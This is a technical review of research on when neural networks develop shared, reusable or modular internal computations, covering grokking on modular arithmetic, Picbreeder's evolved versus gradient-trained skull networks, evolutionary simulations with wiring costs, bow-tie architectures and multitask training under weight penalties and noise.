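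Availability has good support. Freeborn cites a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks to memorize completely random labels, which leave no regularity to find. This proves that patchwork is possible, though not that it is likely. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, try to count. For a task built from P reusable parts, in a network with L layers of W units, they calculate that the compositional solutions make up at most

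W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L−1)))

of all the solutions with low loss. With four parts and three layers, the limit is about 1 in 10,000 at a width of 8 and 1 in 44 million at a width of 80.

Do and colleagues also claim that in the smallest network that can do a task, nearly all solutions are compositional, so training has to find one. Their formula contradicts this. For four parts with two inputs each, the smallest network has three layers of eight units, which is the case where the limit is 1 in 10,000. The count supports the claim that patchwork solutions are common, but it does not explain how small networks would avoid them. Training may still find compositional solutions even if they are rare, because gradient descent does not pick solutions at random.

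Freeborn argues that training, because it works by small adjustments, naturally reaches local fixes before general rules. Shortcut learning fits this argument well. For example, image models often rely on an object's texture instead of its shape. But when pathways in a network compete, the network can learn the shared solution faster because it serves more tasks. Experiments that vary the number of tasks find that either kind of solution can come first.

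### Memorizing and generalizing as tasks multiply

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers to infer a task from examples in the input. Once trained, the models do this without any change to their weights. In one setting, the model is given balls drawn from one of D training urns and predicts the next ball. A memorizing model stores the contents of all D urns and infers which one the balls came from. A generalizing model estimates the contents from the draws, so it can also handle a new urn. The other two settings used linear regression and classification.

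For a fixed length of training, raising D moved the models from memorizing to generalizing. When D was fixed at a middle value, the models learned the general rule first and memorized the separate entries later in training, which is the reverse of Freeborn's order.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both effects as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training tasks but takes more information to specify, and that amount grows with D. Suppose, for illustration, that each urn takes 50 bits to store, the general rule takes 1,000 bits, and memorizing saves 0.01 bits per prediction. With 100 urns, memorizing needs 4,000 extra bits and becomes the better choice after 400,000 predictions. With 200 urns, it needs 9,000 extra bits and 900,000 predictions. In reality, the saving per prediction also shrinks as the number of urns grows, which delays the switch further.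 They found that the time before models switched to memorizing grew more than proportionally with D. Their full formula, with three fitted constants, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

The threshold between the two strategies therefore depends on the length of training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) places it between 10 and 100 training tasks in one setting with 100 examples per context. The loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100.

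*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) attributes the transition to the relative speeds at which memorizing and generalizing circuits form. In the paper's small transformer, the two kinds of circuit developed largely independently, and the number of tasks at which the model began to generalize depended on how memorization slowed as tasks were added. Near this threshold, solutions fell into two distinct groups instead of blending. All this concerns tasks that share a rule. A model that applies a general rule may still hold several internal copies of the same quantity, which could not be detected from its predictions.

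### Modular addition and the late switch

Freeborn argues that a patchwork is stable because, once it answers every training example correctly, the loss no longer drives the network to reorganize it. The example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock: with a modulus of 12, 10 + 5 = 3. Power and colleagues (2022) and Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on a random subset of the possible pairs of numbers. The models soon answered the training pairs perfectly but did no better than chance on the remaining pairs. Much later, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to almost 100 per cent, a delayed generalization called *grokking*.

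Nanda and colleagues found that the final network used one algorithm, based on rotations, for every pair. With a modulus of 12, the number 10 becomes a rotation of 300 degrees and 5 becomes one of 150. Together they make 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90, the angle for 3, so the sum wraps around without a separate step. For a general modulus m, a number a becomes the angle 2πka/m for some whole number k, and the network gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/m), which is highest when c is correct. The network combines several values of k to make the right answer stand out.

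These networks were trained with weight decay, which kept penalizing large weights after memorization had almost eliminated the training error. Each memorized pair needs some weight of its own, while the rotations serve all m² pairs, so the network could give the same answers with smaller weights by switching to rotations. The change inside the network was gradual, and Nanda and colleagues detected the rotation structure well before accuracy jumped.

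Later work contradicts Freeborn's statement that without weight decay the network would stay in memorization indefinitely. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. All eight runs with weight decay generalized, after a median of 98,000 steps, and so did all eight runs without it, after a median of 1,255,000 steps. They also cite earlier reports of generalization without weight decay, including one in which the weights were growing as the network generalized.

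In this setting, then, weight decay made the switch about 13 times faster but was not necessary for it. An experimenter who stopped at 500,000 steps could easily have concluded that the network was stuck. One likely reason is that perfect accuracy does not bring the loss to zero. The usual loss for such models keeps falling as they become more confident in the right answers, so a small gradient remains. (Sheppard and colleagues judged the slow runs by their accuracy on unseen problems, and did not check whether they had found a rotation algorithm.)

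A different pressure worked faster still. A second, small network was trained to compress the main network's activations, and the main network was penalized for whatever the small one could not compress. The best version cut the median to 8,000 steps with weight decay and 11,000 without, although two of the eight runs without weight decay failed to generalize. Another version without weight decay generalized in only one run of eight, so a poorly suited pressure can also prevent the switch.

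Freeborn contrasts networks trained on modular addition with ordinary language models, which, according to Nikankin and colleagues (2025), do arithmetic with a collection of separate rules of thumb. Freeborn suggests this is because nothing in the language models' training favors simplicity in arithmetic in particular. But language models also split numbers into pieces differently, and arithmetic is only a small part of their training data, so this contrast cannot isolate the effect of pressure for simplicity.

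### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that gradient descent towards a fixed objective tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. The network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms (fractured), and mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with each other (entangled). Ideally, each concept would have a single mechanism, separate from the others.

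Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each image by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. The researchers took the network behind an image of a skull, converted it to a standard layered form, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The trained network's image looked identical to the original.

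Because the inputs are the pixels of an image, a neuron's responses to all of them also form an image, which makes the whole computation visible. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and later layers used it to build the features of the skull. The trained network had 12 layers of irregular patterns and became symmetrical only at the output, so it apparently computed the two sides separately. Changing single weights in the evolved network could widen the mouth or close an eye, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture.

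The researchers suspect that the order in which features are discovered matters. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, before any image resembled a face, and later images inherited it. Gradient descent instead optimized directly for the finished image.

This comparison shows that gradient descent can miss a solution with more reuse even when the network can represent it. It doesn't isolate the cause, because Picbreeder also had human selection, networks that grew over time and no fixed target. In an earlier study, Woolley and Stanley (2011) evolved networks directly toward Picbreeder images, without human choices, and got larger networks than the originals. This suggests that the target matters more than gradient descent does.

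The inference from the skull network to large language models is much weaker. A network that draws one image sees every pixel in training and gains little from reuse, whereas a language model has to add numbers in many different contexts. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation. They report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got both right, but they acknowledge that it could have learned either one general procedure or more special ones. GPT-3's failures are also ambiguous, since a model with a single adder could fail to pass it the right numbers when the question is about animals.

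Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that many internal encodings fit the same data equally well, so fitting the data cannot rule out the fractured ones. This supports the hypothesis, but the argument is theoretical and the paper offers no experiments.

Do and colleagues reply that gradient descent can reach a more orderly solution if the network has the right depth and connections. They repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained the rest, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical features. Networks pruned to the same size by standard methods scored zero on their test, which counts the weights that can be changed while a vision-language model still recognizes the picture the network draws. The test is lenient because it also counts weights that have little effect on anything.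 The orderly structure disappeared when one network had to draw three images, so adding tasks does not automatically bring unification, at least when there are only three.

Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the hypothesis's original proponents, applied their compression penalty to networks trained to draw a butterfly. Successful runs produced more symmetrical features than ordinary gradient descent did, but the outcome varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. One version contained many redundant neurons with regular patterns, so a penalty can make a network more regular without making it compute each quantity only once.

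This difference in organization affects how much networks forget when they are trained further. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) put both kinds of network through 20 cycles of further training on altered images. The evolved networks lost only a little of their original performance, while those trained by gradient descent forgot much faster. But the gradient descent networks forgot far less when the new images varied in ways that fit the regularities they had already learned.

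## Simulated evolution under changing goals and wiring costs

Biologists who study why organisms have modular parts use simulations that can change one factor at a time, unlike the Picbreeder comparison, which changed several at once.

A simulation starts with a population of small random networks. The computer scores each network on a task, copies the better ones more often, randomly changes (mutates) the copies' weights or connections, and repeats this for thousands of generations. The researcher can keep the task fixed and switch a cost on or off. Because the simulation uses no gradients, the cost can be anything measurable, including the number of connections.

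### Goals that share subproblems

Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved logic circuits and small neural networks. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reports that a fixed goal did not produce modular networks, and that networks that started out modular quickly became less so. Kashtan and Alon then alternated between goals built from the same subproblems, and called these goals *modularly varying*.

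The retina task uses eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side count as objects. One goal is to report whether both sides contain an object, and the other is to report whether either side does. Both goals need a left detector and a right detector, so only the final step of combining their outputs changes when the goal switches.

When the goals alternated in this way, modular networks appeared and evolution went faster. *Evolution of Modularity*, an online summary of a chapter in Alon's textbook, reports that the goals for the logic circuits switched every 20 generations. Goals that varied at random did not produce modules.

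*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports the same effects in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each individual is a matrix that maps inputs to outputs, and its fitness falls as its errors and the squared size of its entries grow. Modularity declines once the goals stop varying.

A made-up example with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the output be a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. The first goal is to output 1 when the input is (1, 1), which requires a₁ + a₂ = 1. The second is to output 1 when the input is (1, −1), which requires a₁ − a₂ = 1. Only a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0 meet both goals, and the output then depends only on x₁. If the first goal never changes, a₁ = a₂ = ½ works equally well, and the squared weights sum to ½ instead of 1. The penalty then gradually moves the network away from the modular solution, so the goals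 have to switch before it drifts far.

### Where varying goals failed

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, point out that the effect appears only at certain switching rates and can fail in other types of network. It failed, for example, with HyperNEAT, a method that evolves a small network to set the weight of each connection from the positions of the two units it joins. Verbancsics and Stanley (2011), in *Constraining Connectivity to Encourage Modularity in HyperNEAT*, describe a 2010 experiment in which HyperNEAT struggled to produce modules under the alternating retina goals and classified fewer patterns correctly than Kashtan and Alon's networks. HyperNEAT did better on the retina problem when the experimenters disabled the connections between the left and right sides, so modules would have helped, even though the search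 did not find them.

Verbancsics and Stanley had the generator determine separately which connections should exist, and started evolution with a preference for short ones. On a fixed task that required separate answers for the two sides, the success rate was as high as 91 per cent, compared with at most 12 per cent for standard HyperNEAT. A distance rule that evolution could not adjust never produced a solution.

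In the simulated gene networks of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), alternating targets also did not increase modularity for any combination of parameters, even in a version where only half of the relevant genes affected fitness. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) had obtained modules by requiring one gene network to produce several patterns under different conditions, so it had to gain new patterns without losing old ones. Modules kept the patterns from interfering with each other, which is a reason to separate computations rather than share them.

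### A cost on connections

Efficient processing alone does not seem to produce modules. Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, concludes that it cannot, although large modular networks were slightly more efficient than non-modular ones.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) added a direct wiring cost. They kept the retina goal fixed at "both sides" and evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs in each condition. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible images that a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also favoured a low sum of squared connection lengths, but this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

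They then took networks that performed perfectly on one goal and measured how many generations the networks needed to master the other. The table lists the median accuracy, modularity and number of generations.

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
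| Runs with a perfect detector for each side | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results. Replacing the cost with a random number did not, so having a second criterion does not by itself explain the effect. Even making mutations ten times as likely to remove connections as to add them did not reduce the number of connections or make the networks modular.

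Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of wiring cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly across the whole range, which helps explain why selection for performance alone did not produce modules. Among the perfect networks with the lowest wiring costs, however, those with lower costs tended to be more modular.

As in Béna and Goodman's networks, a high Q doesn't necessarily mean that the parts of a network have distinct functions. The connection cost also raised Q on a task without natural parts, reporting whether any four pixels were black, though by less than on the ordinary retina task. The detectors are better evidence of distinct functions, but they appeared in fewer than half the runs. Sparse wiring may also partly explain the faster adaptation, since a network with fewer connections has less to adjust.

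These experiments are mainly about separation. In the retina task, only the final "both" or "either" computation requires the detectors' outputs. After the goal changes, descendant networks can use the old detectors for a new purpose, but this reuse happens across generations, not within one network.

Separation can also help networks learn and remember. Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks that had to learn which foods were poisonous in alternating summers and winters. Networks that evolved with a connection cost learned the foods faster and retained more from earlier seasons. Because the two seasons had no foods in common, sharing offered little benefit and risked overwriting one season's knowledge with the other's.

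### Intermediate results in a hierarchy

*The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a connection cost also leads networks to build answers in stages. The main task has eight binary inputs, and one way to solve it has three stages. The first checks whether both inputs in each of the four neighbouring pairs are 1. The second groups those four results into two neighbouring pairs and checks whether exactly one result in each pair is 1. The third checks whether both remaining results are 1. For the input 00110111, the first stage gives 0, 1, 0, 1, the second gives 1, 1, and the answer is 1. Only the final answer affected a network's performance score.

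Networks with and without the wiring cost reached similar final performance, but those with the cost got there faster and had neurons that solved many more of the intermediate problems. Without the cost, networks tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer. A network counted as solving an intermediate problem if a threshold on one neuron's output gave the right answer for every input. This test probes a single neuron without intervening on it, so it does not show that later neurons use the result.

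Hierarchy and modularity were closely correlated, so Mengistu and colleagues added a condition that rewarded low connection cost but penalized modularity. These networks were no more modular than those selected for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more intermediate problems and adapted faster to a new task. A connection cost can therefore produce useful intermediate results even without increasing modularity. But each of those results again feeds only one later step, so sharing them would save nothing in this task.

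### Bow-ties and the rank of the goal

A *bow-tie* network has many inputs and outputs but a narrow middle layer, called the waist. All information passes through the waist, so the outputs must depend on the same few quantities. This makes the waist the closest evolutionary counterpart to a reusable internal variable.

In *Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology* (2015), Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues studied when networks evolve a waist, a narrow intermediate layer. Most of their networks were linear, so each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values. A goal matrix G specifies the desired output for every input, and a network meets the goal when the product of its layers' weight matrices equals G.

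Suppose the three desired outputs are

- x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃
- 2x₁ + 4x₂ + 6x₃
- 5x₁ + 10x₂ + 15x₃.

All three outputs are multiples of m = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. The network can compute m in one middle node and multiply it by 1, 2 and 5, which takes three incoming and three outgoing connections. If it computed m separately for each output, it would need nine incoming and three outgoing connections.

The goal here has rank 1. The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank sets a lower limit on the width of the waist. If a layer has w nodes, every output is a weighted sum of the w values in that layer, so at most w outputs can be independent. A goal of rank 3 therefore needs at least three nodes in every layer. If the rank equals the number of inputs and outputs, no bow-tie can meet the goal exactly.

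A low rank permits a narrow waist but does not require one, since many networks with full-width layers also meet the goal. Whether a narrow waist evolved depended on the type of mutation. In some simulations, a mutation added a random number to a weight, while in others it multiplied the weight by a random number close to 1. Multiplication tends to shrink connections. For example, a weight that rises by 10 per cent and then falls by 10 per cent ends at 99 per cent of its original value. Multiplication also changes a weight near zero very little, so the weight tends to stay near zero. Multiplicative mutations therefore create a bias against connections, even though fitness includes no explicit wiring cost.

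With six nodes per layer and multiplicative mutations, the waist was as narrow as the rank allowed in about 80 per cent of runs. With additive mutations, it was wider than necessary in 94 to 97 per cent of runs. Friedlander and colleagues counted only the active nodes, those the network depended on enough that removing one changed fitness by more than 0.1 per cent. The waist usually stayed at the original rank even when random changes of up to about 1 per cent to the goal matrix made the goal only approximately compressible, but larger changes widened it.

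They also evolved a nonlinear network with a four-pixel retina and four outputs, which indicated whether there was an object on the left, on the right, on both sides, or on either side. Two facts determine all four outputs: whether there is an object on the left and whether there is one on the right. Of the runs that reached a nearly perfect solution, 75 per cent of those with multiplicative mutations and 45 per cent of those with additive mutations produced a layer with just two active nodes. Unlike in Clune and colleagues' task, several outputs depend on the same facts at the same time.

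The rank determines how many quantities the waist must carry, but not which ones. If a linear goal requires two quantities, m₁ and m₂, two nodes can carry them separately or carry m₁ + m₂ and m₁ − m₂. Both designs have the same width and preserve the same information. A narrow waist is therefore good evidence of sharing, but it does not guarantee that each meaningful variable has its own node.

### From random mutation to gradient training

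Itoh, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the evolution of bow-tie architecture in signaling networks*, found that the waist depends on the size of the starting weights as well as the rank of the goal. When the weights started very small, a waist appeared early in evolution whatever the rank. It lasted if the goal had low rank but widened again if the goal had full rank. When the weights started large, usually no waist formed, even for a goal of rank 1.

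A waist could persist after the goal that favoured it had changed. Itoh and colleagues let networks adapt to a goal of rank 1, then switched them to a series of full-rank goals. The waist stayed narrow for 10,000 generations, although a network with a narrow waist cannot meet a full-rank goal exactly.

To explain the effect of starting weights, they replaced mutation and selection with a modified form of gradient descent, in which each weight's rate of change is its gradient multiplied by the weight. This version reproduced the main results. In a simple case, while the outputs are still far from the goal, the strength of a middle node grows in proportion to its own square. If two nodes start at 0.02 and 0.01, the second is at about 0.02 when the first reaches 1. If they start at 0.6 and 0.3, the second is at 0.375 when the first reaches 1, so the difference is much smaller.

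Ordinary gradient descent lacks the extra factor. In the same simple case, both nodes grow exponentially at the same rate, so when the first reaches 1, the second reaches 0.5. They also come to carry the same weighted sum of the inputs. The network has compressed its information into one direction, but that direction spans two nodes, so counting active nodes would not reveal a narrow layer. Small starting weights can favour sharing under both rules, as they did in Saxe and colleagues' race between pathways, but the narrow layer depends on the multiplicative rule.

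The evolutionary experiments therefore show that some costs can change which solution a search finds, but the effect may not be the same size in gradient training. The number of connections changes in whole steps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, and researchers have to prune connections or penalize the size of weights instead. These substitutes can favour different solutions. In the two-weight example with the first goal fixed, counting connections favours the modular weights (1, 0) over (½, ½), penalizing squared weights favours (½, ½), and penalizing absolute weights favours neither.

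## Training experiments with several tasks and limited resources

To find which of a network's weights do a particular job, Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and then trained a *mask* on one subtask. The mask is a list of on-off switches, one for each weight. They rewarded accuracy on the subtask and penalized every switch left on, so the mask tended to keep only the weights needed for the subtask.

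Comparing the masks for two subtasks shows how many weights they share. A stricter test is to invert one subtask's mask, which deletes the weights that subtask needs, and check how well the remaining network performs the other.

### One operation in two places

In the first experiment, the network received two two-digit numbers and a code for whether to add or multiply them, modulo 100. Both operations used the same input and output units. The two masks overlapped more in the first and last layers than in between, so the network had partly separated the operations despite their common inputs and outputs. (Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which explains some of the low overlap.)

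In the second experiment, the network had to compute a+b and c+d, again modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each sum. One adder could have done both jobs, but the masks for the two sums shared few weights. When the researchers deleted the weights that a feedforward network needed for the first sum, accuracy on that sum fell to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the second was still 94 per cent. They repeated the test with an LSTM, a recurrent network that applies the same weights at each of several steps, and accuracy fell to 2 per cent on the first sum but stayed at 100 per cent on the second. When they presented the two pairs one after the other, so that the network had no reason to compute both sums at once, accuracy was 4 per cent on the first sum and 96 per cent on the second.

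Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They had expected routing numbers to a common adder to be easier to learn than addition itself. But the adder had only two possible uses, and by the break-even rule, two separate adders can then take fewer resources than a shared one, even if routing adds only a modest amount.

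A third experiment hints at what happens when weights run short. One network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different way. The last layer had the fewest weights and ran out of unused ones first, so later tasks had to use weights that earlier tasks already needed. This overlap does not prove reuse, since the same weights can take part in different computations.

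### A penalty on the weights

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) varied a cost directly in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 units. It received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and had to output the last seven bits of a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b) all at once, with seven separate output units for each.

The researchers used an *L1* penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights. Weight decay pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, but an L1 penalty pushes equally hard all the way to zero. It therefore removes weak connections rather than just shrinking them.

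To find out which rules used which weights, they set each of the 194,700 weights to zero in turn and measured the change in each answer. (For measurements during training, they estimated these changes from gradients.) For each rule, they kept the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects. They then scored how specialized each weight was. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a weight's effect that fall on the five rules, the score is

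(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight scores 1 if it matters to only one rule, 0.375 if it matters equally to two, and 0 if it matters equally to all five. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with weights that have larger effects counting more.

Without a penalty, the median scores for the weights leading into the three hidden layers were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 at the end of training. With a penalty strength of 1, the second and third were higher, at 0.440 and 0.481. With a strength of 5, the third reached 0.883, up from 0.516 a fifth of the way through training. Doubling the strength to 10 did not raise it further (0.874). The weights leading into the first hidden layer stayed much less specialized at every strength, and many of them were used for several rules.

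This pattern matches where the mask experiments found sharing. All five rules use the same inputs but have separate outputs, and they share the layers near the inputs, while the layer closest to the outputs specializes. In Csordás and colleagues' addition and multiplication task, where both operations used the same inputs and outputs, the masks also overlapped more in the last layer.

The type of penalty mattered as well as its strength. At strength 5, weight decay produced less specialization in the deeper layers than the L1 penalty, and the parts extracted for each rule were larger and less accurate. A penalty on the square root of each weight's size behaved like L1. Tests with logical rules, images of digits and a small transformer also produced parts that worked better on their own rule than on the others.

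In a separate comparison with shorter training, one network trained on all five rules predicted 76.4 per cent of the output bits correctly on average, while five networks trained on one rule each averaged 86.8 per cent. The five networks together had nearly five times as many weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of interference between rules from the effect of size.

### Whether a(a+b) uses the sum

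The fifth rule lets the network reuse a value, because it could compute a+b once, output it for the first rule and multiply it by a for the fifth. The L1 penalty favours this design. A unit that computes a+b and feeds two computations needs two incoming and two outgoing weights. If all four have size 1, they add 4 to the penalty, compared with 6 for two separate units.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the extracted parts could be combined. They made one copy of the network with only the weights for addition and another with only the weights for multiplication. The first copy computed a+b. The researchers rounded each output to 0 or 1 and fed the result, together with a, into the second copy, which returned a(a+b). In another arrangement, they computed a² and ab separately and fed both into the addition copy. At penalty strengths 5 and 10, both arrangements did at least as well on the fifth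 rule as the original network, without retraining. Both also worked when the original network had trained without a penalty, but the parts were then much larger.

This shows that a trained multiplier can accept a sum from a trained adder, but not that the original network ever connects the two. The researchers routed the sum themselves, which was easy because inputs and outputs used the same binary format. Inside the network, the sum reaches the output units too late for any other computation to use it. If the network uses a+b to compute the fifth rule, the sum must also exist in a hidden layer, and the researchers did not look for it there. An intervention could settle this by replacing the hidden activations with those for a different sum and checking whether the first and fifth answers both change to match.

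The other results also leave open whether the network uses a shared sum. The rebuilt version, which runs the network's adder and multiplier in sequence from outside, sometimes did better than the original. This is weak evidence against a shared sum, because if the original already used them in sequence, the rebuilt version should improve on it little beyond the benefit of rounding the bits. In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the importance of one rule in training by five. Emphasizing a(a+b) improved accuracy on addition, as expected if the network used a shared sum, but it also improved accuracy on b², which isn't needed to compute a(a+b). Emphasizing addition made every rule worse on average, including addition. These runs used a learning rate 500 times higher than the experiments on penalty strength, so unstable training may explain some of these results.

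The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation because they count individual bits, and guessing gets half of them right. On the fifth rule, the least accurate original network scored 78 per cent. If its errors were independent, it would get all seven bits right less than a fifth of the time. A rebuilt version can therefore match the original's accuracy without calculating the answer reliably.

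### Fewer neurons, fewer connections and more tasks

Some experiments limit a network's resources instead of penalizing its weights. Béna and Goodman varied the number of neurons in their two modules, the number of connections between them and the correlation between their inputs. The modules specialized more when neurons and connections were scarce. In an earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), the two modules had to communicate to solve the task, and specialization depended on very sparse connections between them.

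These experiments did not measure reuse, and limiting connections could even reduce it. If one module computes a result that the other also needs, having few connections between them makes the result harder to pass on. The second module may then have to compute it again, even as the two become more specialized in other respects.

Adding tasks to a network of fixed size also makes resources scarce. In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) trained recurrent networks on tasks that involved working memory, decisions, classification and withholding a response. Small networks became more modular as the number of tasks increased. A larger follow-up, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2026), compared training on one task, several at once, and several in sequence. Training on several tasks increased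 modularity, most clearly when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity to represent them.

Networks that learned the tasks one after another became the most modular and kept performing well when the researchers pruned connections. The order of training therefore matters as well as the number of tasks. Shi and colleagues mention another result from this study: when the researchers kept a network's learned pattern of connections but reset its weights, the pattern still improved later learning, particularly when capacity was limited. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the wiring itself. However, we can't determine from a good wiring pattern whether two tasks use the same variable.

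Gradient training can also penalize wiring length. *Growing Brains* (2023) gave each neuron in a recurrent network a position in space, penalized connections by length, and swapped neurons' positions where this reduced the penalty. Neurons with similar functions ended up close together and connected to each other. The networks also balanced accuracy and sparsity better than networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty. Penalizing wiring has a similar effect in evolved networks, though here too the result concerns grouping rather than reuse.

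*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) provides stronger evidence of reuse. A *dynamical motif* is a recurring pattern of activity that carries out a specific computation. One example is a ring attractor, a set of stable states arranged in a circle, which can store an angle. The network used the same ring attractor in tasks that required it to remember an angle or another circular quantity. In networks restricted to positive activations, separate clusters of units carried out the motifs, and disabling a cluster impaired particular abilities.

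This is function reuse, which Csordás and colleagues did not find. Recurrence alone cannot explain the difference, since their LSTM was also recurrent. One possible explanation is that many of the tasks used the memory for angles, while only two would have used the adder. The mask experiments suggest that the difference may also depend on whether the tasks receive their data through the same inputs.

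When reuse is built into a network by hand, training does not have to produce it. In *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, Patil and colleagues compared ordinary dense networks with networks designed to include shared modules. Reusing modules made learning more efficient and improved generalization, especially when data were scarce. Reuse can therefore be worthwhile even when training would not produce it.

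### Noise that grows with activity

A biological neuron's firing tends to vary more as its firing rate rises. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) tested whether such noise leads networks to separate their computations. Their networks received four numbers and had to apply a different function to each, so a network could solve the task well with four independent pathways.

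In one set of experiments, each unit received random noise with variance σ²|h|^α, where h is the unit's activity. With α = 0, the variance was the same for every unit, and training produced no modules. With α = 1 or α = 2, the variance grew with activity, and the networks separated into four groups of connections.

The reason is that when a unit feeds the next layer through a weight w, its noise adds an average squared error of σ²w²|h|^α. When α is 0, this error is proportional to w², so the noise has the same effect as weight decay. Weight decay penalizes two units that carry x₁ and x₂ as much as two that carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, because the squared weights add up to 2 in both cases. When α is 2, the error is proportional to w²h², so strong connections from active units add the most error.

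Even this was not enough to produce modules in a linear network, because the expected penalty there, the product of each unit's squared incoming and outgoing weights, is also the same for the separate and mixed designs above. A linear network did form modules with α = 1 when each example had only one nonzero input. In nonlinear networks, modules were weaker with activation functions that level off for large inputs than with ones that keep rising.

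Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and used w²h², summed over the network, as an ordinary penalty, which also produced modules. A related effect may occur in standard training, because engineers often use *dropout*, which randomly switches off units. This adds noise with variance proportional to h², and a dropout rate of 5 per cent produced modules in the same task.

The penalty did not prevent mixing where the task required it. In one version, the network had to combine two of the four inputs before applying the functions. It did so in the first layer and kept four separate pathways after that. When the task required combining two results at the end, the network kept the pathways separate until the last layer.

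However, the number of examples needed for separate modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the need to learn which inputs do *not* affect each output. To learn that, the network needs examples spaced closely along every input at once, and each added input multiplies the number of small regions to cover. If five intervals per input are enough, two inputs give 25 regions and four give 625.

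Qian and colleagues also tested whether modular networks handle new regions of the input. They trained networks to compute a bell-shaped function of x₁ and x₂ on examples in which both numbers had the same sign, then tested them where the signs differed. In the modular network, separate parts processed x₁ and x₂ before later layers combined them. This network was almost as accurate in the new region as in the training region, while fully connected networks did much worse. Each part of the modular network had learned to square its input, as the function requires.

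This result does not show that the noise penalty improves generalization, because the researchers built the modular networks for this test by hand and trained them with weight decay only. In two or three of 20 runs, the modular network fitted the training examples but failed in the new region. A network can fail this way if it gives each square the sign of its input, adds the two and ignores the sign of the total. This correctly gives x₁² + x₂² when the inputs have the same sign, but the squares partly cancel when the signs are opposite.

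### Seven tasks about the same cities

The seven tasks in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) all depend on the same hidden facts, the locations of 5,075 real cities, whereas the four functions in Qian and colleagues' first task had nothing in common that a network could reuse. Park trained small transformers on code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross. The training data didn't include coordinates, but a model that worked them out could use them for all seven tasks.

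Park compared how different models arranged the cities in their activations, using a similarity measure that equals 1 if two arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale. Models trained on a single task differed considerably, sometimes even when only their random starting weights were different. Models trained on two tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common. In layers 4 to 6, average similarity was about 0.85 for models trained on two tasks and no higher for models trained on three. In layer 3, similarity rose further with a third task.

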